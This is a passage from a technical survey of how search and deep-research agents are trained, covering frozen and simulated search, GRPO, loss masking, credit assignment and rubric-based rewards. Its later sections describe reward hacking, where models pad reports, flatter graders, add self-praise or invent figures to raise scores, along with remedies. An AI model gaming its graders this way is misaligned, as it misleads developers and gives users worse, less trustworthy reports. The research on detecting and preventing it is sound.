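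Ning and colleagues designed the service for testing, and found that report-writing agents did about as well with it as with commercial search. GPT Researcher, an open-source tool, covered 64.7% of the key points for a set of questions with the frozen copy and 60.6% with its usual search service. This comparison favours the frozen copy because the key points came from ClueWeb22 pages that people had clicked on. The frozen copy also can't help with questions about recent events, such as an election last month.

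Coelho and colleagues trained their models with the same service and then switched them to live search. Their very small model, with 1.7 billion parameters, averaged 66.0% on seven multi-hop tests and matched or beat earlier systems with up to 7 billion. The skill clearly carried over to live search, but it is harder to say how much was lost in the switch, because the earlier systems also differed in their training data and methods.

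Tan and colleagues trained SearchMaster entirely on a frozen collection of about 15 million documents. On BrowseComp-Plus, also frozen, training raised accuracy by 30.1 points for the 9-billion-parameter model and 17.8 points for the 27-billion-parameter model. On five live-web tests, the average gain was about 10 points for each model. Because the tests differ in difficulty, the difference is only a rough measure of how much of the gain is lost on the live web. One possible cause of the loss is that training and BrowseComp-Plus used the same retrieval model to rank documents, while the live-web tests did not.

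*ZeroSearch* (Sun, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) trains the agent without web pages. When the agent sends a query, another language model makes up five documents of about 30 words each. That model's instructions contain the original question, the correct answer and a word telling it to write either "useful" or "noisy" documents. The proportion of noisy documents grows during training, slowly at first, so that the agent learns the basics before it has to deal with bad results.

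Sun and colleagues trained the same 3-billion-parameter model with Google and with simulators of different sizes, then tested every version on Google. Averaged over seven question sets, the model trained with Google scored 32.8%. Models trained with simulators scored 30.5% when the simulator had 3 billion parameters, 33.5% when it had 7 billion, and 34.5% when it had 14 billion. Training with simulated search worked about as well as training with Google. It replaced search fees with the cost of running the simulator, which used four graphics processors in addition to the four used for training.

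However, all seven sets were older and easier ones, including HotpotQA. A simulator that has been given the answer can include it in a document even when the agent's query was poor, which a real search engine would not do. For questions like WebSailor's, it would also have to keep its invented facts consistent through dozens of searches. A frozen copy of real pages looks like the safer substitute for long research runs.

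## Reinforcement learning on search tasks

OpenAI's system card of February 2025 partly describes the reinforcement learning behind its first deep-research model. The model learned to search, click, scroll and interpret files, to run Python code, and to combine information from many websites. It practised on browsing tasks that OpenAI had created for the training. Some had a known answer, while others were open-ended and came with a rubric. A second model reasoned about the responses before scoring them.

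Google has disclosed less about its training. Haas and Basu Mallick say only that Google used multi-step reinforcement learning for search and trained its December 2025 agent to make fewer false claims and write better reports.

Neither account gives the algorithm, the number of attempts or the size of the improvement. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) gives a fuller account of how the Chinese company trained its own commercial search agent. It cites OpenAI's deep research as earlier evidence for "end-to-end" reinforcement learning, in which a single model learns planning, searching and answering together from complete attempts at a task.

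### The usual order of training

Open projects usually train a search agent in two or three stages. The optional first stage, mid-training, continues the model's original training to predict text, but on material about agents. The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), on Alibaba's open agent, explains that ordinary web text contains few research-level questions and few examples of an agent choosing actions. Without mid-training, a model therefore has to learn to act as an agent and to follow instructions at the same time.

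Alibaba's team generated questions, plans, chains of reasoning and decisions for mid-training. They trained the model first on sequences of up to 32,000 tokens and then on ones of up to 128,000, and mixed in a little general text to preserve its broader abilities. *Tongyi DeepResearch* doesn't establish how much mid-training helped, but *Youtu-LLM* (2025) compares versions of a small model with and without it. Training on 340 billion tokens of agent data improved performance by more than 6%, and a significant part of the gain came within the first 34 billion.

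Next, in supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates good runs. This teaches it to format tool calls reliably and work in a reasonable way, so that at least some of its later attempts succeed. The final stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model can find strategies that the example runs didn't contain.

Coelho and colleagues measured how much the last two stages added to the accuracy of two small models, averaged over seven sets of mostly multi-hop questions.

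| Model size | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 43.9% | 55.2% | 64.9% |
| 4 billion parameters | 59.8% | 64.1% | 68.7% |

Both stages improved both models, but the larger one improved less. This is one reason a commercial model, which starts out much stronger, might not improve as much on similar questions.

### Learning from a group of attempts

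Most open search agents use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close variant. The model attempts the same question several times, and each attempt earns a reward, usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. The training software then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

```
A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

r_i  = reward for attempt i
A_i  = advantage: how much better or worse attempt i did
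       than the group as a whole
```

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Training then makes everything the model wrote in the two successful attempts more likely and everything it wrote in the six failed ones less likely.

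Rarer outcomes get advantages that are larger in magnitude. If seven of the eight attempts succeed, each success gets +0.38 and the single failure gets −2.65. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

A second rule limits the size of each update. For every token, the software divides its probability under the updated model by its probability when the model made the attempt. It calls this ratio ρ and maximises the average of

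```
min( ρ × A_i ,  clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A_i )
```

where "clip" holds ρ between the two limits. With ε set to 0.2, a token from a successful attempt that had a 10% probability earns no further credit once its probability passes 12%. This stops a few lucky attempts from changing the model too much at once.

An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), uses the same limit but trains a second model to predict how well a run will turn out, then compares the actual result with that prediction. GRPO doesn't need the second model, but it needs several attempts at every question, and a search agent may run dozens of searches in each attempt.

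### Why training ignores the text of web pages

Much of a search agent's trajectory is text the model didn't write. The model might write 300 tokens of reasoning and a query, then receive an 8,000-token page. If the run succeeded and the training software treated all tokens alike, most of the update would teach the model to reproduce that page. The model might also learn to make up search results instead of waiting for real ones.

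Developers therefore exclude, or mask, the returned text from the loss, the quantity that training minimises. They multiply each token's contribution to the loss by 1 if the model wrote the token and by 0 if a tool returned it. The model still reads the returned text, which affects what it writes next.

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without masking. The model averaged 43.1% across seven question sets with masking and 34.3% without it, and masking improved the score on every set. Newer projects still use masking, including *EG-GRPO* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) and *LEXIHORIZON* (Nong, Wen and Liu, 2026).

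### Search-R1

Jin and colleagues trained Search-R1 without an imitation stage, so it helps show what reinforcement learning can do alone. Their instructions told the model to reason and allowed it to search any number of times. Each search returned three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The reward was 1 if the final answer matched the stored answer exactly and 0 otherwise, with no reward for searching or for sensible reasoning.

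The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 43.1%, while a model of the same size that was given search results with the question averaged 30.4%, a relative gain of 41%. For models with 3 billion parameters, the relative gain was 20%, from 27.0% to 32.5%. Reinforcement learning without a search engine brought the larger model to only 27.6%, so the improvement didn't come only from better reasoning.

Over about the first 100 training steps, the model's responses became shorter as it dropped filler words. They then grew longer again, and the model searched more often, although the reward depended only on the answer.

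Coelho and colleagues credit Search-R1 with establishing GRPO as the standard method for search agents, but Search-R1's best result came from PPO. Jin and colleagues found that GRPO learned faster but that its reward collapsed if training ran long enough. Neither method had consistently higher final scores. PPO did better with the 7-billion-parameter base model (43.1% against 35.0%), while GRPO did slightly better with the instruction-tuned version (39.6% against 38.5%).

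Exact matching is strict, since "NYC" would fail if the stored answer were "New York City". Coelho and colleagues report a later comparison in which the 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 scored 54.2% on the same seven sets with an automated grader. More lenient scoring may not explain all of the 11-point increase, because other test conditions may also have differed.

### Kimi-Researcher and Tongyi DeepResearch

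Search-R1 answered fairly simple questions from a fixed copy of Wikipedia. Kimi-Researcher, which Moonshot AI released in June 2025, is much closer to a deep-research mode. It has a text browser, a tool for running code and a search tool that can run several queries at once. On an average task it takes 23 reasoning steps and explores more than 200 web addresses. Moonshot AI did not give the model's size.

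Moonshot AI reports that training raised the model's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many academic fields, from 8.6% to 26.9%, and attributes almost all of the gain to reinforcement learning. The figure comes from the company's own test, and without the model's size or the amount of training, nobody can compare it properly with the open projects. Still, it shows that a company got a large improvement from the kind of training OpenAI described.

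The company preferred reinforcement learning to imitation partly because good example runs are hard to produce for long tasks and depend on the tool versions in use when they were recorded. Its main algorithm was REINFORCE, a simpler and older relative of PPO and GRPO that adjusts the model's choices in proportion to the reward they led to. The reward depended on the outcome and was reduced for longer runs.

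Alibaba disclosed that Tongyi DeepResearch has 30.5 billion parameters and uses 3.3 billion of them for each token. The agent can search the web and Google Scholar, open pages, read files and run Python. It scored 43.4% on BrowseComp, 32.9% on Humanity's Last Exam and 70.9% on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks that often require several tools. Wu and colleagues got a similar BrowseComp result in their own test, which allowed up to 120 tool calls per question. These scores reflect all three training stages, so they don't isolate the gain from reinforcement learning.

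Alibaba's team changed the search environment as training progressed. For mid-training, they generated most of the data without real searches, using either the model's own knowledge or a local simulation. They also tested reinforcement-learning methods in the simulation, and moved to the live web only for the final training, using the methods that had worked. As a result, most of the failed experiments did not use expensive search services.

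Tongyi DeepResearch was among the best open agents when it came out, but newer models have passed it. In October 2026, Luo and colleagues listed BrowseComp scores of 67.6% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 74.9% for Kimi-K2.5. Their table groups both models with agents trained on proprietary data, so it does little to explain the improvement.

### When all the attempts score the same

Questions on which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails waste a lot of computation under GRPO. If a model has probability p of answering a question correctly, the chance that K attempts all get the same score is

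```
p^K + (1 − p)^K
```

For a hard question that the model answers correctly with probability p = 0.1, the chance that every attempt in a group fails is 43% with eight attempts and 66% with four. The software has to run all the searches before it can detect that the group is useless.

One existing remedy is to sample extra questions and discard the useless groups. Coelho and colleagues argue that discarding them is a mistake, because the model may be able to answer a question after more training that is too hard for it now. A question that looked too easy can also become useful again if the model starts getting it wrong, or if its earlier successes were partly luck.

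Query recycling puts questions that are currently useless for training back in the pool and removes a question only after it has contributed to an update. In a training run with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 10,000 questions, about 20% of the questions went from useless to useful at some point. By the end of training, recycled questions supplied about three quarters of the groups of attempts that the model learned from. Questions that had been too easy made up 40% of those recovered.

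With the same total of 84,500 attempts, recycling raised the smaller model's average from 64.9% under ordinary GRPO to 66.0%, and the larger model's from 68.7% to 71.3%. Part of the larger model's gain came from sampling extra questions, which alone raised its average to 69.7%. The method therefore adds a modest two points or so but requires no additional attempts.

Recycling can't help with questions that remain too hard. At the end of training, these were still the largest group for the smaller model, while nearly half of the sampled questions had become too easy for the larger one. A fixed set of questions eventually stops matching the model's ability, which is a good reason to have the model write new ones as it improves, as SearchMaster does.

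### Working out which search helped

GRPO gives the same advantage to every step in an attempt. If a successful run made twelve searches and only three found anything useful, the other nine also get +1.73. In a failed run, a search that found the key page gets −0.58 because the model later misread that page. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. It gets worse as runs get longer, because a single score covers more decisions.

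*Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Wang, Xi and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge model to divide credit among the searches in a successful run. The judge checks whether each search found new and relevant evidence, and whether the model's reasoning at that point was correct. Only searches that pass both checks receive credit. If the average credit is 1.73 per search and two of five searches pass, each of those two gets 1.73 × 5/2 = 4.33 and the other three get nothing, so the average is still 1.73.

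Failed runs keep the ordinary equal division. A sensible search can fail because the document collection doesn't contain the answer, and Wang and colleagues found it too hard to identify which step caused a failure. The judge agreed with human experts 95% of the time on a sample of 97 searches.

Luo and colleagues reward individual search steps using the chain of facts behind each synthetic training question, which developers usually discard once they have the question and its answer. After a run, a judge model finds the first retrieved text that supports each fact, and the step that retrieved it earns a reward. If there are five facts, each is worth 0.2. Where possible, the method compares a step only with steps in other attempts where the agent had already found the same facts, since a fact is easier to find when the agent already has others.

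This idea has become popular. *STAMP* (2026) describes a method that also credits the search or page visit that first found verified evidence, and *KnowGPO* (2026) proposes comparing attempts according to what the agent has learned so far.

| Method | Model | Test | Ordinary GRPO | With credit for useful steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | 400 hard questions from seven sets | 21.0% | 22.3% |
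| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | The same questions | 29.9% | 31.4% |
| Luo and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | GAIA | 34.8% | 45.9% |
| Luo and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | BrowseComp | 6.7% | 8.0% |
| Luo and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | GAIA | 42.7% | 49.1% |
| Luo and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | BrowseComp | 10.3% | 11.1% |

Every score went up, but most gains were small. A 1.5-point increase on 400 questions amounts to six more correct answers, although Wang and colleagues averaged four responses to each question, which makes the result somewhat more reliable. The large gains on GAIA did not carry over to BrowseComp, where even the improved 30-billion-parameter model scored 11.1%. FORT-Searcher's imitation training produced scores above 60% on that test, so the starting model and the training data can evidently matter far more than how credit is divided.

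A judge that checks only one criterion can also lower the model's score. When Wang and colleagues had the judge check only for new evidence or only for correct reasoning, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 28.6% and 29.2% respectively, both slightly below ordinary GRPO.

Luo and colleagues also noticed that successful runs had typically found only 42% of the facts the questions were supposed to require, compared with 26% for failed runs. They reasonably take the gap as evidence that finding more facts leads to correct answers. But since successful runs typically found fewer than half of the facts, models also seem to reach the answer often through a shortcut or a guess. Rewarding every listed fact might teach a model to collect evidence it doesn't need to answer the question. That would waste searches on a test with one correct answer, though it might be useful for writing a report.

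### Rewards for using fewer searches

When the reward depends only on the final answer, a correct answer after 50 searches gets the same reward as one after 10. The user has to wait for the extra searches, and the company has to pay for them.

Moonshot AI's remedy was to reduce the reward for early steps in long runs. In a correct run of T steps, step i receives

```
r × γ^(T − i)
```

where r is the reward for the outcome and γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ were 0.95 (the company didn't publish the real value), the first step of a correct ten-step run would receive 0.63, and the first step of a correct 30-step run only 0.23. A wrong answer earns nothing from being short.

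The danger of such a rule is that it also discourages necessary searches. Mo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CRISP*, tried to avoid this by penalising only the redundant ones. A large model works backwards through a completed run from the final answer and asks of each step whether it added evidence that the later useful steps didn't already provide. Because this takes one call to the large model for every step, Mo and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on its judgments to label a whole run at once. A correct run then earns

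```
1 + 0.1 × K / (K + 0.7 × T)
```

where K is now the number of useful steps and T the number of redundant ones. A run with four useful and six redundant steps earns 1.049, and one with four useful and two redundant steps earns 1.074. This difference is tiny when other attempts in the group fail and earn 0. When every attempt succeeds, however, it is the only difference left, and dividing by the standard deviation enlarges it. Groups that would teach the model nothing under ordinary GRPO can therefore teach it to be more economical.

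Mo and colleagues compared this with ordinary GRPO and with OTC-GRPO, which penalises all tool use. A turn here is one round of tool use. The second test, HLE-Verified, is a corrected version of Humanity's Last Exam.

| Training | BrowseComp accuracy | BrowseComp turns | HLE-Verified accuracy | HLE-Verified turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 17.6% | 11.5 | 17.1% | 4.4 |
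| Correct answers only | 36.2% | 31.0 | 33.0% | 9.9 |
| Penalty for all tool use | 29.4% | 21.2 | 31.9% | 4.6 |
| Penalty for redundant steps (CRISP) | 35.7% | 26.3 | 33.4% | 6.6 |

The general penalty saved the most searches but lowered the BrowseComp score by almost seven points. CRISP reduced the number of turns by 15% on BrowseComp and by a third on the other test, with almost no change in accuracy. On BrowseComp, the model made fewer searches but opened slightly more pages, so it seems to have spent less time rewording queries and more time reading what it had found.

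To check the labels, Mo and colleagues took 100 runs, removed the final answers and had the model continue from only part of each run. It scored 33% when given only the steps labelled useful and 27% when given only those labelled redundant, compared with 35% for the full runs. The labels seem to pick out important steps, but the difference between the useful and redundant steps is only six questions.

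The accuracy figures also need careful interpretation, because Mo and colleagues trained their model on 80% of BrowseComp's questions and tested it on the remaining 260 or so, which were very similar. The comparison between rewards is still fair because all the versions were trained this way.

### Keeping long runs stable

The model in that experiment nearly tripled its number of turns when only correct answers earned a reward. A model can solve harder questions with longer runs, but they can also make training break down.

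Nong and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, on the live web. Their search engine was sensitive to wording, so the agent often had to try several names or phrases to find the right page. Many runs filled the 64,000-token context window before reaching an answer and scored zero. The model then began to write less and use its tools less, and the average reward fell almost to zero. By the end, it gave a valid answer to only 67% of test questions.

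Doubling the window to 128,000 tokens raised that share to 99.9%. Nong and colleagues also limited what their agent, LexiHorizon-9B, kept in the window. It keeps all its reasoning and tool calls but only the five most recent tool results, and the software replaces older results with a short marker. Without this rule, the reward stayed flat throughout training even with the larger window.

| Version | XBench | WebWalkerQA | BrowseComp-ZH |
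|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no search training | 51.1% | 32.0% | 36.4% |
| 64,000 tokens, old results removed | 22.8% | 15.6% | 12.8% |
| 128,000 tokens, old results kept | 49.6% | 30.0% | 31.6% |
| 128,000 tokens, old results removed | 59.8% | 35.9% | 38.5% |

All three tests measure web search, and BrowseComp-ZH is a Chinese counterpart to BrowseComp. The version with both changes did better than the original model without reinforcement learning, but the other two versions did worse, so a team that had tried just one of the changes might well have concluded that the training didn't work.

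Removing old results also let the agent search for longer. It averaged 55 tool calls with the rule and 30 without, even though its context window held less than half as much text at the end. But a removed page may contain something the agent hadn't written down. Nong and colleagues found 55 runs in which the software had removed evidence for the answer. In 44 of them, the agent had already recorded that evidence in its reasoning. The 11 runs in which the evidence was lost all had more than 40 tool calls.

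Moonshot AI had faced the same problem a year earlier. An agent that didn't manage its context could fill its context window within ten rounds. Kimi-Researcher learned to keep important information and drop unneeded documents, which allowed it to run for more than 50 rounds. In an early test, a model trained to manage its context used 30% more rounds and performed better than one trained without context management.

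LexiHorizon's reward encourages more tool calls, the opposite of CRISP's. Each call raises the reward for a correct or partly correct answer by 0.5%, up to 15% after 30 calls, while a wrong answer earns no bonus. Penalties for repetition discourage the model from padding a run with the same text. Nong and colleagues wanted the bonus to make the agent persist after a badly worded query failed. All their trained versions received it, so its separate effect is unknown.

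The two approaches may suit different stages of training. A model needs an incentive to keep searching if it gives up too early, but probably needs one to stop if it already makes 30 searches per question. Commercial developers have a financial motive to reward shorter runs, but OpenAI and Google don't say in their accounts of training whether they do.

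## Rewarding reports that have no single right answer

Software can't score a report on "Should we go electric?" by comparing it with a stored answer, because two good reports might recommend different things. Even a report with a sensible recommendation could leave out repair costs or cite pages that don't support it.

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, tested how well search agents write reports after being trained on short answers. One of these agents, Search-R1, averaged 14.9 out of 100 across four tests. Qwen3-8B, an ordinary model of similar size, averaged 36.5 when it was just given ten search snippets with the question. Search-R1 is built on an older model, which may explain part of the difference.

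Tongyi DeepResearch did much better, scoring 50.0, but was still 15.6 points below DR Tulu, the 8-billion-parameter model that Shao and colleagues trained on report writing. About ten of those points come from a single test in which half the marks are for citations, which Tongyi DeepResearch doesn't produce. It covered the required content on that test almost as well as DR Tulu (89.5 against 92.4). A strong agent trained on short answers can evidently find most of what a report needs, but its training didn't teach it to cite its sources.

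Skills seem to carry over better from writing reports to answering short questions than the reverse. DR Tulu's reinforcement learning used only report questions, yet its accuracy on three short-answer tests rose from 58.0% to 61.3%.

*Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese AI company StepFun, argues that "search is not research". Training on questions with one answer rewards an agent for collecting scattered facts, but writing a report also requires weighing those facts and combining them.

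OpenAI had a model grade its open-ended training tasks against rubrics. It hasn't disclosed who wrote the rubrics or how it turned them into a reward, so the steps below come from published research projects.

### From a list of criteria to one score

Experts write the criteria for some tests, but training needs thousands of rubrics, so most projects have a language model write them.

StepFun writes the rubric before the question. A strong model first writes a hidden summary of a task and a set of weighted criteria. It labels each criterion as something the user asks for, something a good report would include anyway, or a fault. The model then writes a user request to fit the criteria and labels each criterion again. If any label has changed, StepFun discards the whole example. A separate model checks that the summary, request and criteria agree.

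These checks can't show that the criteria capture what readers want. When StepFun had a model draft rubrics for the company's own test, the scores differed from people's judgments, and staff had to rewrite much of the draft. StepFun still relied on models to write and check the rubrics it used for training.

Once the agent has written a report, an automated grader reads it and gives a verdict on each criterion: 1 if the report meets it, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. In DR Tulu, the software combines the verdicts like this:

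```
score = sum of (weight × verdict) over all criteria
        / sum of the positive weights
```

Faults have negative weights, so a report with enough of them can score below zero. This score replaces the 1 or 0 given for a correct or wrong answer, and the rest of the reinforcement learning is unchanged.

StepFun found that graders disagreed most, both with each other and with human experts, over whether a report "partly" met a criterion, so it removed half marks. A report now gets no credit for partly showing a desired quality and the full penalty for partly showing a fault.

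Grading a report can take dozens of calls to a model, so StepFun also trained a cheaper grader to imitate a strong model's scores and explanations. StepFun thinks the quality of the criteria often matters more than the grader's ability. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) similarly concludes that cheaper models can grade citations as well as the best ones if the criteria are specific enough.

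The finished model, Step-DeepResearch, has 32 billion parameters. It scored 61.4 on ResearchRubrics, a test with expert-written criteria, compared with 56.2 for the best other open model StepFun tried. The company didn't test a version without reinforcement learning, so how much the rubric rewards helped is unknown. When it compared the full model with a version without mid-training, human reviewers preferred the full model's report on 30 tasks and the other's on 21, with 19 ties, a difference that could easily be chance.

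### Criteria that change during training

A fixed rubric has to cover in advance everything that could make a report good or bad. Shao and colleagues note that a model writing criteria from memory may not know the subject well enough, particularly if it is recent. Only 22% of the criteria written this way stated a specific fact that the report should contain. The rest were vague, such as "discuss benchmarks", which a report can satisfy with a passing mention. When the model searched the web before writing the criteria, the share that stated a specific fact rose to 56%.

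Even a well-informed rubric can miss bad habits, because its writer can't predict which ones a model will develop. In a small experiment, Shao and colleagues trained a model on a single request for a survey of a research field. The rubric's only criterion was that the survey mention the field's first paper. Some of the model's answers contained Python code, which the rubric did not discourage.

DR Tulu's solution is to keep adding criteria based on the model's own attempts. For each question, training proceeds as follows:

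1. Before training, a model searches the web and writes initial criteria, which stay in force throughout.
2. The agent makes eight attempts at the question, using real searches.
3. A rubric-writing model, GPT-4.1, reads all eight attempts, the search results behind them and the existing criteria. It writes up to five new criteria that separate the better attempts from the worse ones. These can reward a useful fact that only some attempts found, or penalise a common fault.
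4. A grader, GPT-4.1-mini, scores every attempt on every criterion, and the scores update the agent through GRPO.
5. The software deletes any added criterion on which all eight attempts scored the same. It ranks the others by how widely the scores varied and keeps the top five.

In the school bus example, one of eight attempts might reveal that the buses in the winter trial used diesel heaters. The rubric-writing model could then add a criterion for mentioning the heaters. Once every attempt mentions them, the criterion no longer separates good attempts from bad ones, so the software drops it. In the experiment with the survey, the new criteria penalised irrelevant code, which became less common.

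The rubric-writing model could also turn a false claim from a web page into a criterion. A model with a search tool checked the added criteria and found no false claims, although it didn't count a claim as false when it couldn't verify it.

DR Tulu first imitated about 16,000 example runs, mostly from GPT-5, and then practised on about 9,000 questions. The reinforcement learning took 70 days.

| Stage | Average on four report tests |
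|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with the same search tools | 31.9 |
| After imitation | 53.9 |
| After 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning | 59.6 |
| After 4,000 steps | 65.6 |

OpenAI's deep research averaged 64.9 on the same tests, but Shao and colleagues took one of its four scores from earlier published results and based two others on samples of 100 questions. DR Tulu's result is still impressive for such a small model.

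The changing criteria account for only a small part of the gain. They added up to two points to the average score on three tests, compared with using only the initial search-based criteria, and the gap was growing as training went on. Basing the criteria on searches also helped a little. A shorter comparison tested fixed rubrics on a model that started at 54.7. After 500 training steps, it scored 54.8 with one general rubric for all questions, 55.6 with criteria written from memory, and 56.7 with search-based criteria. Long training with reasonably specific criteria seems to matter most.

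The method doesn't depend on a strong grader. When Shao and colleagues replaced both GPT models with Qwen3-8B, the model DR Tulu started from, the average score after 1,000 steps was 58.3 instead of 59.6.

### Rewarding the plan

Credit assignment is a problem for reports too, since a low score could come from a bad plan or from bad writing. *DecomposeR* (Hussain, Wu and Lu, 2026) rewards the plan and the writing separately.

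Their agent, also based on Qwen3-8B, writes its plan as a diagram of connected boxes. Some boxes are searches, others combine search results into a partial conclusion, and the last one is the report. A plan for the bus manager might feed repair records and electricity prices into a box on running costs, then combine that with a box on winter range. After seeing the first search results, the agent revises the plan once. The revised plan earns

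```
0.4 × coverage + 0.3 × search quality + 0.3 × structure
```

or zero if the software can't read it. Coverage measures how closely the boxes match the rubric for the question, using a numerical comparison of meaning. Search quality is higher when the queries match the rubric and differ from one another. Structure rewards plans with several distinct branches that share evidence. The software can calculate all this before the agent has written a word of the report.

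In the next stage, Hussain and colleagues keep the planner fixed and train the writing. Half of the reward is for covering the points the plan assigned to each partial conclusion. The other half depends on the score a grader gives the final report using a rubric, and on how many of the words in the partial conclusions reappear in the report.

These two stages raised the average score on three report tests from 46.4 after imitation training to 51.7. Training both parts at once, with a single reward for the final report, gave scores 3.7 to 4.7 points lower, depending on the test. Both the order of training and the rewards differed in that comparison, so it's unclear which mattered more.

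To check whether the plans themselves had improved, Hussain and colleagues gave plans from different models to the same writer, GPT-4.1. Its reports averaged 44.2 with plans from the imitation-only model, 46.8 with plans from the jointly trained model, 49.6 with plans from DecomposeR and 49.4 with plans from GPT-5. DecomposeR's small model had therefore learned to plan about as well as a much larger one, at least for this format.

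However, DR Tulu started from the same model and scored higher on all three tests in its own evaluation. The evaluations used partly different graders and samples, and DR Tulu was trained on far more questions. Even so, good results don't require a separate reward for the plan.

### Rewarding reasoning that follows the evidence

*Beyond Correctness* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents use what they find by having a grader check whether Search-R1's reasoning after each search was consistent with the results. On HotpotQA, a multi-hop question set, the reasoning was consistent only 56% of the time. Some models moved on to the next query without discussing the results at all.

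Their method, VERITAS, adds two small rewards to the one for a correct answer:

```
reward = 1.00 × answer is correct
       + 0.05 × reasoning follows from the search results
       + 0.02 × answer appears in the last piece of reasoning
```

A 14-billion-parameter grader judges the middle term. Xu and colleagues trained it on 24,000 examples labelled by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and its judgments matched a human's in 91 of 100 cases.

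The best version used only the first two terms. Averaged over seven question sets, it raised the share of reasoning steps that followed from the evidence from 60.8% to 69.7%, and accuracy from 43.1% to 44.7%. The grader used in training also judged whether the reasoning followed from the evidence, so part of that gain could come from learning to produce reasoning that this grader scores highly. The accuracy gain is small but doesn't have that problem, and three repeated training runs gave similar results.

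When Xu and colleagues applied the extra reward from the beginning, the model learned to satisfy the grader at the expense of accuracy. Its score for following the evidence reached 76.6%, but only 43.3% of its answers were correct. They then rewarded only correct answers for the first pass through the training data and phased in the other reward afterward. VERITAS would be more useful for reports, where readers have to trust many separate claims, but these tests all used short-answer questions.

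### Higher scores without better reports

Researchers call this kind of behaviour reward hacking: the model raises its score without doing the task better. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a grader's score as the sum of three parts:

```
grader's score = true quality + grader's bias + random error
```

The bias might favour long answers, flattery or claims by the model that its own work is thorough. Training raises the total score, so if exploiting the bias is easier than improving quality, the model will learn to exploit it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions earlier work in which models added wordy self-evaluations that fooled the grader. The researchers then added criteria against this.

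A longer report can score higher even with an unbiased grader, because it has more chances to meet each criterion. DecomposeR's reports grew longer during training. Hussain and colleagues attribute this to better coverage and note that their reward has no term for length. But the reward counts how many planned points and words appear in the text and deducts nothing for other material. They acknowledge that matching by similarity can give too much credit to text that resembles a required point but is incomplete. A model could exploit this by repeating the wording of its plan.

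Citation rewards have their own loopholes. DR Tulu's citation reward mainly averages a score for each claim, based on whether the cited passages support it and are relevant, and doesn't depend on the number of citations. An agent can score well by copying sentences from its sources word for word, which Shao and colleagues give as an example of what their changing criteria can penalise. The formula also gives full marks to claims that need no citation. If two of four claims have good citations and the other two lack ones they need, the average is 0.5. Adding four obvious statements would raise it to 0.75.

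Padding can raise a report's reward. In an invented example, two attempts answer the bus manager's question. The short report gives only the loss of range from the state trial and a careful estimate of charger costs, both correct. The padded one is 20 pages long. It lists every bus on sale and praises cleaner air, but says only that range "may fall in winter", that chargers "can be a significant investment" and that repair costs "vary".

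| Criterion | Weight | Short report | Padded report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the loss of range in winter | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Estimates the cost of chargers | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Compares repair costs with diesel | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Lists available buses and prices | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Describes the health benefits | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Score with half marks** | | **0.50** | **0.65** |
| **Score without half marks** | | **0.50** | **0.30** |

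The padded report scores higher until the developers remove half marks, as StepFun did. But the agent could then make up a figure, such as a 10% loss of range, which would fully meet the first criterion and put the padded report ahead again at 0.60. To prevent this, the criterion has to include the fact itself, as in "says that range fell by 30% in the state trial". The padded report then drops back to 0.30. Without half marks, however, an honest report that contains only part of the evidence gets no credit for it.

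StepFun had this problem with an earlier version of its model, which scored 57 on ResearchRubrics, higher than most competing open models. Human reviewers found that the model tended to pile up fragments of information instead of analysing them. The rubric checked whether each point was present, so a list of fragments could pass. When the developers asked for fewer lists and more depth, the model often stopped writing too early and left points out. They then changed the training examples to teach the model to turn its findings into connected paragraphs. A grader compared reports in pairs and kept a new one only if it had more depth and better logic without losing coverage.

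*Rubric Dropout* (2026) tests a simpler remedy on medical and science questions. With ordinary rubric rewards, the model learned to get higher scores from the training grader without writing better answers, and a stronger grader confirmed this. The remedy leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the model can't tailor its answers to one fixed list. All attempts at the same question are graded on the same remaining criteria, which keeps their scores comparable. Leaving out 30–50% of the criteria worked best. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to repair faulty criteria before training begins.

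Developers also need a measure of progress other than the training reward. Shao and colleagues found that the versions of DR Tulu with the highest training rewards weren't always the best on outside tests, and suspect that some had adapted to the training grader's preferences. Graders need testing too, and *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) provides a benchmark for those that score research reports.

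## Tests with one correct answer

The simplest way to test a search agent is to ask it questions with known answers and count how many it gets right. Companies announcing a deep-research mode or a new search model usually report scores on at least one of four such tests: BrowseComp, GAIA, Humanity's Last Exam and DeepSearchQA. These tests measure whether an agent can find an answer, but not whether it can write a good report with sound citations, which other benchmarks try to grade.

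### What the tests ask

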